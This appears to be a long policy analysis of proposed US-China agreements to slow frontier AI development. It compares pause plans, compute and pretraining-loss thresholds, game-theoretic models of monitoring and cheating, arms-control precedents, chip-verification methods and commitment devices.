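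Companies would have to make their AI research public. This would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous breakthrough, or for a government to train a model to be secretly loyal to it. A secret project with smuggled chips would also struggle to keep up with the open projects. The governments would try to slow the discovery of better methods, so progress would come mostly from more computing power, which they can count.

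These terms reverse the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's in one important way. America would keep its advantage in computing but publish the methods that its companies now guard. China would receive those methods in exchange for opening its data centres to inspection, so Beijing would probably find Plan A more attractive. Washington is harder to persuade, as Trump has already argued that a leading country should not open its technology to its rival.

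Open research is also the plan's most disputed feature. A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that someone would publish a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware that inspectors would not find. The reader wanted governments to limit advanced research to people with security clearances and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories. The project answered that Plan A already includes serious efforts to slow the discovery of better methods, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

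Finnveden's point is strong, because a shared secret would make a deal between the two governments less stable even if it kept terrorists from using the method. But publishing would not help either if the method ran on a few hundred chips. Both versions depend on nobody finding such a method soon.

The project is not firmly committed to the open version and said it would consider stricter limits on research if there were enough political support and someone found a way to reduce the harm. It also said that Plan S, a much longer halt, is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A. Another reader would leave research alone and restrict the supply of chips instead, and thought this could gain 15–30 years in many cases. The project's main argument against relying on a very long halt is that any treaty will eventually collapse and the race will resume, so the outcome depends on how much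 safety research people finish before then.

### Taking turns to wait

*Before Parity* (2026) proposes a smaller bargain, a reciprocal delay in which whoever passes a capability threshold waits while defences catch up. If a new model were unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, engineers could use the time to repair them.

Suppose America is 6.5 months ahead and each country must stop advancing for three months after it passes the threshold. America passes it first, and its lead shrinks to 3.5 months while it waits. China reaches the threshold 3.5 months after America resumes and then waits too, which restores the lead to 6.5 months. If China refuses to wait, America has permanently lost three months of its lead but is still ahead. If the required wait were nine months, China would reach the threshold while America was still waiting and could take the lead by refusing to wait.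 A delay is therefore much less risky for the leader if it is shorter than the lead.

The leader might lose less than this arithmetic suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China would be 13–14 months behind, instead of 6–7, if it could not follow American work closely. If American progress stopped for a while, Chinese companies would have fewer new models and proven methods to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. By contrast, Scher and colleagues expect that if America paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months.

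Anthropic has tried something similar on its own, and now waits 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading American developer wait 60–90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates, and that the company alone decides which work is exempt as safety research. Beijing and Washington would have the same doubts about a delay in the other's country. Each side would need to see when a model passed the threshold and whether large-scale training had stopped.

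### Computing power, research or measured capability

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can count. But the right limit changes quickly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

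California's law on advanced AI uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that reliance on this number had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes 10²⁴, a hundredth of California's threshold, and deliberately set this limit slightly below the leading models of August 2025. It would still cover most serious projects today, but not forever.

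If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. If it falls ninefold a year, these times halve. The table shows how this would affect inspections. The chip numbers are new calculations for a 90-day training run, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how fast an H100 works. The last column follows their judgement of what intelligence services could find.

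| Operations needed | When, if the need falls threefold a year | H100s needed for 90 days | Chance of finding a secret site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Now | About 13,000 | Good |
| 10²⁵ | In about 2 years | About 1,300 | Uncertain |
| 10²⁴ | In about 4 years | About 130 | Probably poor |

Lowering the agreement's threshold does not make 130 chips easier to find. A government that relies on counting chips must therefore also slow research or accept that its agreement will stop working after a few years.

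Plan A has the same weakness. backslashN (2026) argues in *backslashN's Shortform* that the plan considered publishing research safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use it. If leading models need less computing than the planners thought, inspectors may stop covering all such clusters much sooner. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers only most of the Claude models, and that the strongest ones may have needed more. This correction is fair, but it affects when the problem would arise more than whether it would.

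Research is harder to limit than computing, since a new training method can fit in a short document. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) favours limiting the computing that companies use for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and C is the computing available for experiments. In this model, halving C slows progress by about 27%. If AI systems increased L tenfold, a government would have to cut C by about 94% to cancel the effect. A limit on experiments alone would therefore have to be severe, but it would not require policing what researchers think or say. Governments could also reduce L by restricting the chips that run AI researchers.

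Limiting measured capability comes closest to addressing what people fear. OpenAI's leaders took this approach in November 2026, when they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a test can show that a model is too dangerous to build only after someone has built it.

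OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing a limit on pretraining loss, which developers can track during training. It measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text before the developer trains it further for particular tasks, so a lower loss means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but notes that companies prepare their text differently, which makes their losses hard to compare.

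Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. His comparison of OpenAI's models, which IT之家 reproduces, shows how much this omission matters. The capability score combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
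|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it is. They still consider a limit on loss better than nothing and would include it among other measures.

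Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the companies. This is sensible for companies under one government, but between rival governments, each added measure means more secrets to reveal and more results to argue about. A simpler combination might work better for rivals. Inspectors would have to be present at any training run above a set size, and the results of a few agreed tests would determine whether the run had to stop. The size threshold would then only be used to choose which projects to inspect, so an outdated threshold would do less damage.

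### An early deal or a late one

Governments have less reason to accept limits early, because the danger is still mostly predicted, and Trump has responded less to forecasts than to incidents. More serious accidents might change his mind, or his successor's.

But AI programmes are becoming more powerful while governments wait. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research in 2026 and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing research. Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half, once the additional computing for experiments is included. On either estimate, a year of delay now allows more progress than it used to.

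Scher and colleagues give another reason to act early. As long as no existing model is dangerous, governments only have to control training. Once companies have a model that can automate AI research, inspectors must also check how people use it, which is much harder. The draft dates from 2025, when existing models did not seem able to speed up research substantially. METR's findings suggest that the chance to control only training may already be disappearing.

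Waiting also makes it clearer who is winning. In the worked example from Gan's model, a country prefers joint restraint to breakout if it thinks the risk of a lone race is above 0.70 − 0.72s, where s is the share of strategic control it expects to have under the agreement. If the leader expects 70% and the follower 30%, instead of half each, the leader's threshold falls from 34% to about 20% and the follower's rises to about 48%. The follower's threshold is then higher than the 40% risk that Gan assigns to a joint race, so the follower would be tempted to cheat even if it thought a lone race was just as dangerous as a joint one. These figures are new calculations from Gan's illustrative values.

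A late agreement that froze both countries where they stood would suit the leader and put off the follower, unless the leader offered something in return. An early agreement could appeal to both governments, because each can still hope to be ahead when the limits start to matter. American negotiators in 1970 had less incentive to compromise on multiple warheads because they were ahead, and their successors spent years worrying about the large Soviet missiles that resulted.

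The best compromise is probably to agree early on limits that take effect later. The governments would first declare their large data centres and announce large training runs in advance, since almost every proposal needs this information. They would then test models from those runs and agree on a test result that would trigger a short reciprocal delay. A longer halt, with restrictions on research, would follow only if the delays were too short for defences to catch up. Each government would accept these conditions before knowing who would reach the trigger first. The leading country might still refuse to stop, because by then it would be closer to winning than when it signed.

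The table compares the proposals. Plan A's design includes a restart in 2040, while the other proposals' end dates depend on what researchers achieve or what the parties negotiate.

| Proposal | Cost to the leader | Cost to the follower | Ease of checking | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreement | Very high: no further use of its computing lead to train stronger models | Very high: no chance to overtake, and no progress in chipmaking | Large sites are easy to find; small clusters and secret research are hard | Twelve months' notice, and surrender or disabling of large chip clusters |
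| Plan A | High: publishes its best methods and accepts a pause | Moderate: opens its data centres but gains the leader's methods | Fairly easy while training needs large data centres | Planned restart in 2040; after an earlier collapse, each side could reach the other's newest computers |
| Reciprocal delay | Low if the wait is shorter than its lead | Low at first, with an equal wait when it reaches the threshold | Moderate: both sides must trust the test and see that training has stopped | Ends when the wait is over |
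| Limit on chip supply, with research left free | High: slows its planned expansion | High if it starts with far fewer chips, unless the limit lets it catch up | Fairly easy for new chips, harder for existing stocks | Open to negotiation |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Moderate: stops larger models but allows gains from later training | Low until it reaches the limit | Hard without access to each developer's data and models | Ends when developers reach an agreed goal in understanding and monitoring AI |

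## Monitoring and the time left to respond to cheating

A government that holds back while its rival secretly continues gets the worst outcome, so it will sign an agreement only if it expects to detect cheating early enough to respond. Gan recalls that in 1989, American officials working on the START nuclear treaty divided this problem into collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Under an AI agreement, a government might have less than a year to do all three.

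### How long the leader has

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. About 81% of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the last stretch depends on the follower's own, slower research.

In a simplified model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap. An initial gap of G then closes after ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ months. A follower that copies nothing takes as long as its lag to catch up, while one that at first gains 3.9 times as much from copying as from its own research takes almost exactly twice its lag.

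The leader's 12-month margin shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The follower's models stay just as far behind, but a secret project that starts later has more computing power. It would catch up in 8.61 months if it started a year into the pause, and in 5.74 months if it started after two years. Inspectors who promised to find any breakout within a year would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow later. Inspectors who took ten months to find a project that began in month 12 would keep that promise, but the follower would already be ahead.

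### The odds that deter a breakout

The amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating depends on what a cheater stands to gain. In the worked example, joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and a successful breakout is worth 3.2. If the rival discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only 1.0, the value of a joint race. If the probability of timely discovery is P, a breakout is worth 3.2 − 2.2P on average. This equals the value of restraint when P is about 32%, so a government does better by complying if it expects a higher chance of timely discovery than that.

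Gan treats discovery as a random event that happens m times a month on average, so the chance of at least one discovery in w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires m to be 0.0319, or one discovery every 31 months on average, so even monitoring this slow can deter cheating.

In this example, monitoring costs each country 27m. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more to each than a joint race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. That limits m to 0.0556 discoveries per month, or one every 18 months. This is just enough to deter cheating when the response window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

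| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Slowest average discovery that deters (months) | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring | Better than a joint race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation fails after month 18.9, less than a third of the way through the five-year pause in Plan A. The two governments could still deter each other at that point, but they would rather race than bear the burden of doing so.

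With a 32% chance of timely discovery, a government that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. It might do so because it miscalculated, or because its leaders valued control more than the example assumes. A 90% chance of timely discovery at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The most that both would pay buys only about a 49% chance. These figures are new calculations from Gan's formulas. They suggest that monitoring at this price could deter a cautious government but would be poor protection if a reckless one broke out.

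### What would buy more time

Gan varies the example to see what keeps cooperation going for longer.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
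| The follower's time to answer a breakout by the leader shrinks too | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. A breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the scheduled restart.

Matched safety research makes the agreement itself more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause falls by about a third if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In the example, a reduction of that size lowers the risk under joint restraint from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of joint restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and monitoring is worth more, so the two governments need a window of only 5.44 months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, but the agreement would still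 last longer than before unless this raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

Tracking where chips go could help in a way the table does not show. Gan assumes that a secret project can draw on the follower's growing computing power. If inspectors followed every new chip into a monitored site, a hidden project would have only the chips it had concealed at the start, so the window should shrink much more slowly. The cheater could still seize the monitored chips, but the inspectors would notice at once.

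Rivals that are nearly equal have less time. A follower with the leader's computing power would depend less on copying and would catch up in 4.4 months, even from six months behind. If the two countries also had equally capable models, a breakout would put the cheater ahead immediately. How long they could cooperate would then depend on how large a lead had to be to be decisive. Cooperation could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead took the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, but it could not start if six months' worth were enough.

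However good the monitoring, deterrence also fails if the wronged government would rather wait than restart development. In the scenario behind the model, where the risks are much higher, it would at first prefer to wait. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. But by then the time left to respond to cheating is shrinking, and cooperation holds only until month 10.4. An agreement made under such danger would need goodwill or some other kind of pressure to survive its first six months.

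If a joint race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but restraint prevents much less harm. So at the baseline price, the governments would pay for adequate monitoring only until month 0.1.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The model covers only one review period, and renewals might make cooperation easier by giving each side more to lose. The model also assumes that every reported violation is real. Even when monitoring is good and affordable, mutual suspicion can still lead to a joint race.

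The assumption that overtaking is decisive is also doubtful. In Gan's model, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes the frozen leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field first, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a crippling cyberattack. If it isn't, the leader has more time to respond than the example suggests.

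### Why inspections frighten the inspected

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the obstacle is usually what inspectors see rather than the cost of inspections, which is small compared with the cost of weapons and wars. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information to attack or outbuild it, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

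In their model, rivals could always reach an agreement if inspections exposed only cheating, even if a cheater could arm quickly and the other side could respond only slowly. With enough access, the other side would learn of the cheating as it began and would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman think that inspections that did not endanger him would have prevented the 2003 invasion.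 It is hard to know whether they are right, since some American officials wanted him gone for other reasons, but captured recordings of his meetings support their account of what he feared.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. But nobody outside an aircraft factory could tell whether it was about to switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors could have found out, but Britain did not want inspections, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If the French had learned this, they might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend them.

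During the Cold War, technology reduced the need for intrusive inspections. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to a similar deal in 1972, once each side could count the other's launchers by satellite without permission. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to verify because those missiles moved around on trucks. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the details of permitted ones.

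Coe and Vaynman draw on archives from very different periods and present strong evidence that officials worried about exposure. The evidence that this worry decided each outcome is weaker, because the governments also had deep political quarrels.

### What a data centre would give away

Satellite images can show a large data centre being built, but not whether the finished site is running a chatbot or training a superintelligence. The United States and China could therefore cap the number of large sites without admitting any inspectors. But each country could keep improving its models inside the sites it already had, much as the 1972 SALT I agreement limited missile launchers but left the United States and the Soviet Union free to add warheads.

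To check how a country uses its chips, inspectors would need access to its data centres, where they could also learn secrets they don't need. American companies would worry about their training methods and their models' weights, which a thief could copy and use. A leak would also leave Washington less time to respond to cheating. Gan finds that halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so inspectors who took ideas home would shorten it.

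China has more to fear than the United States from a count of its chips. Like interwar Britain, it might not want its rival to see how little it has, and an honest count could also reveal smuggled chips. Both countries would be revealing the locations and layouts of their facilities, which would help anyone planning sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that little separates monitoring a rival's progress from stealing its secrets.

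American data centres may be somewhat easier to open to inspectors than Chinese ones. In Coe and Vaynman's account, inspections are less risky where civilian companies own the sites and the press already reports on much of what happens there. But that openness means China needs inspections less, since it can learn a lot about American AI without them. During the Cold War, the same imbalance in openness led the United States to ask for inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them.

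The best remedy would be an equivalent of the missile-factory sensor, a device that checks one agreed fact and reveals nothing else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly describes the ideal scheme as one that shows compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes a pessimistic view, noting that inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons, whereas no accepted measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to limits on what AI can do, but a weaker one to limits on training, because electricity use and the traffic between chips are physical quantities that a sensor can record.

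The resource cost of 27 per unit in Gan's model understates the drawbacks of monitoring, which can also leak information. Either government could easily afford the monitoring equipment in Plan A, so choosing methods that leak less may extend an agreement more than choosing cheaper ones.

### What negotiators could use in late 2026

An agreement would have to ensure that known chips are used within the rules, track new ones and find hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that finding hidden chips will fail first. The other two tasks involve chips that inspectors already know about or can track from the factory.

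Large data centres are fairly easy to find. One with about 10,000 H100s uses around 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. One automated classifier of satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling units much like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. Satellites could therefore just about detect a site with the roughly 13,000 chips needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, but they would probably miss a site designed for a tenth of that.

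These estimates assume nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 chips, and they can't rule out 100,000, though hiding that many would be difficult. Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for, many times more than a secret project would need.

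*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to spot secret data centres. New chips come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that sales of these $400 million machines are much easier to trace than $40,000 purchases. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip factories, or Washington would have to guess their output.

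Location checks on chips already sold could come fairly soon. In one method, a chip answers a signal from a trusted server at a known place, and a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this approach as non-invasive and suggests using American export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement could adopt. However, a location check does not show what the chip is doing.

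Governments could station full-time inspectors at each data centre, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes less intrusive options: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between them, and sensors that measure power use. Each could eventually show whether a data centre had run only the work it declared, but for now a capable government could probably get around all of them. One difficulty is that both sides must trust recording equipment that either might have tampered with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to remove the need for a processor that both trust.

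Research is harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known technique could find every cluster that small. But inspectors could review the code for large training runs at declared sites and look for methods that nobody had published or reported. A cheater could still invent a method in secret but would struggle to use it on a large scale.

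Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects, and both are available now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. This would work best while research still takes many people, because a secret project in which AI systems did most of the work would have far fewer potential informants.

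| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness in late 2026 | Main risk to the inspected country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large sites, and sometimes secret projects | In use | Little that it can prevent |
| Declared sites and chip counts | Whether known sites hold the chips their owners report | Practical with existing methods, if both governments agree | Reveals its strength and possible targets |
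| Tracking new chips | Chips that go missing between factory and data centre | Feasible while few companies make them | Reveals its supply |
| Resident auditors | Forbidden work at declared sites | Well tried in nuclear plants, new for AI | Theft of models and methods |
| Chip features, traffic recorders and power sensors | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Needs development and testing against cheats | Low if the equipment is secure |
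| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Ready to set up | Leaks of unrelated secrets |

Imperfect monitoring methods can add up. Three independent methods, each with a 12% chance of exposing a breakout in time, would together have the 32% chance that is enough to deter one in Gan's example. Actual methods may not be fully independent, though, since a small project with a few loyal staff would be harder for all of them to find.

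### From discovery to response

A government that receives a warning still has to decide whether to believe it. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has a secret project, and that monitoring would detect it 32% of the time. If monitoring also raised a false alarm 5% of the time when there was no project, only about a quarter of alarms would be real. A leader who restarted superintelligence development after every alarm would usually be ending an agreement that the other side was keeping.

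A quick inspection of the suspected site could settle many of these cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand one at short notice, and the inspected country has no right to refuse, but no government has ever used this power. An AI agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself. Iraq shows the danger of going further and treating refusal as proof of a secret programme. The inspected country should therefore have another way to address the suspicion, such as letting a neutral team check the chips while screens and documents are covered.

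Governments can also be slow to act on violations they are sure of. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, complains that Washington tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiations. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles gives this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking it but did not withdraw until 2019. In Gan's example, every month that a restart takes shortens the agreement by about four months, so even a much faster response would be too late. Negotiators would need to settle in advance how many days each side has to explain an alarm, admit inspectors and decide whether to restart, and to shorten those deadlines as the pause goes on.

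## Commitment devices: binding a government to its promise

Response deadlines help only if both governments still feel bound by them after a violation occurs. No court can make a great power keep a promise, so a government that wants a rival to believe its promise has to make breaking it impossible or harmful to itself.

Patell and Guest study the promise about use, in which the United States would pledge not to threaten other countries' survival, however powerful its AI became. They leave agreements between several countries to later research.

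Much of their reasoning also applies to a promise not to build superintelligence, but a government would break that promise earlier. It can break a promise about how it will use superintelligence only once it is dominant, when nobody may be able to punish it. It breaks a promise not to build as soon as it starts a secret project, when it is no stronger than before and its rivals can still respond. A smaller penalty may therefore be enough to deter it, provided the penalty arrives before the project succeeds.

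### Four ways to pay for a promise

In Patell and Guest's model, America first makes a costly commitment, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds off, America gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive American government would gain a great deal by using it and a restrained one would gain nothing, but the rival doesn't know which kind it faces. Suppose, for illustration, that each side loses 10 in a war, that an aggressive government gains 50 from dominance, and that the rival loses 100 if America dominates it.

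| Kind of cost | When the government pays | AI example | Could an aggressive government imitate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, and it would break the vow later unless the penalty was at least 50 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A large one-off payment for research on making AI systems obey rules | Yes, and it would pay more than a restrained government |
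| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A permanent yearly budget for the same research | Yes, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Chips or money in the hands of a third party | Yes, but it would then keep the promise if the deposit was at least 50 |

Tying hands relies mostly on reputation, which Patell and Guest doubt is a strong enough deterrent. American voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary if their country gained from it, and foreign governments can punish only a country that still needs them. If the penalty were large enough, trustworthy and untrustworthy governments would both make the promise and keep it, so the rival would be safe even if it never learned which kind it faced.

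Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive government gains more from avoiding a war. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 10 to prevent an attack, since it would lose that much in a war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 60, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. It would therefore match any sacrifice that a restrained government was willing to make. Installment costs have the same flaw. In Kydd's model of conciliatory gestures, by contrast, a sacrifice could reveal that a side was trustworthy because the trustworthy side gained more from cooperation.

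The problem also affects a promise not to build superintelligence. In Gan's example, an agreement is worth 1.5 more than a joint race to a government that keeps it, and almost 2.0 more to a government that plans a secret breakout and sees only a 10% chance of being caught in time. The cheater would therefore give up more than the honest government to sign.

Giving up time works somewhat differently from giving up money. Even an aggressive American government might agree to stop its largest training projects for three months, since a smaller chance of dominance is better than a war. But the pause would shrink America's lead, so the rival would be safer whatever America intended.

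### When power or leaders change

Patell and Guest identify two general obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a country may become so strong that penalties which once deterred it no longer matter. Hong Kong is a possible example. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised to preserve the territory's freedoms and way of life for fifty years after the handover in 1997. China's economy was then smaller than Britain's. By 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, China's economy was about five times the size of Britain's. Britain said the law broke the declaration. China denied this, and its foreign ministry had already called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance. Britain could do little beyond protesting and offering many Hong Kong residents a route to citizenship.

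The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that leaders or their aims may change. In Patell and Guest's model, even a rival that is sure today's American government is restrained will attack if the chance of a later change is too high. The highest chance it will tolerate is its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. With the numbers above, that is 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. If each presidential election had a 5% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the risk would be just under 10% after two elections and about 14% after three, so even a sincere promise would reassure the rival for only about a decade.

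American withdrawals from past agreements give rivals good reason to worry that an election could undo a new one. The clearest case is the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. During the talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

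Both obstacles were present when America left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The 1972 treaty barred nationwide missile defences so that each superpower stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. The Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2, but President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 without asking Congress. He wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea, and Russia was by then far weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Bush gave the required six months' notice, so he broke no legal promise. But Russia's leaders could still conclude that America had accepted mutual vulnerability only while it had little choice.

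The American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 is weaker evidence of unreliability, because the United States accused Russia of having already deployed a banned cruise missile, and America's NATO allies agreed. But American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build intermediate-range missiles, so the treaty might have come under pressure anyway.

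Russia's record is worse. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, it promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. In March 2014 President Vladimir Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, to which Russia had made no binding promises.

Some Chinese promises have failed because nobody defined the terms. Standing beside President Obama in September 2015, Xi said that China had no intention to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. China later put missiles, which it describes as necessary defences, on the artificial islands it had built there. An AI agreement that banned "dangerous" training without setting a numerical threshold would invite the same kind of dispute.

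### What could bind a government, and how soon

The table compares the main devices. The dates for chips follow from published estimates, and the others are rough judgements.

| Device | What it binds | Who could undo it | How soon it could exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | A country's leaders and companies | Its legislature, or leaders who find a loophole | Within months, once legislators agree |
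| Sovereignty rules in model specifications | The AI systems that developers train to follow them | The developer, or anyone with a full copy of the model | Now as a statement; nobody can yet make them reliable |
| Limits built into chips | New chips that contain them | The signing governments together, or one government slowly by making ordinary chips | Mid-2032 to early 2035, if work starts in January 2027 |
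| Assets in escrow | The owner, as long as it values the deposit | The custodian, or a government able to seize the deposit | Months for money, perhaps two or three years for data centres |
| Shared or mutually vulnerable facilities | The computing power inside them | The host country, or a government that builds elsewhere | Perhaps two or three years |
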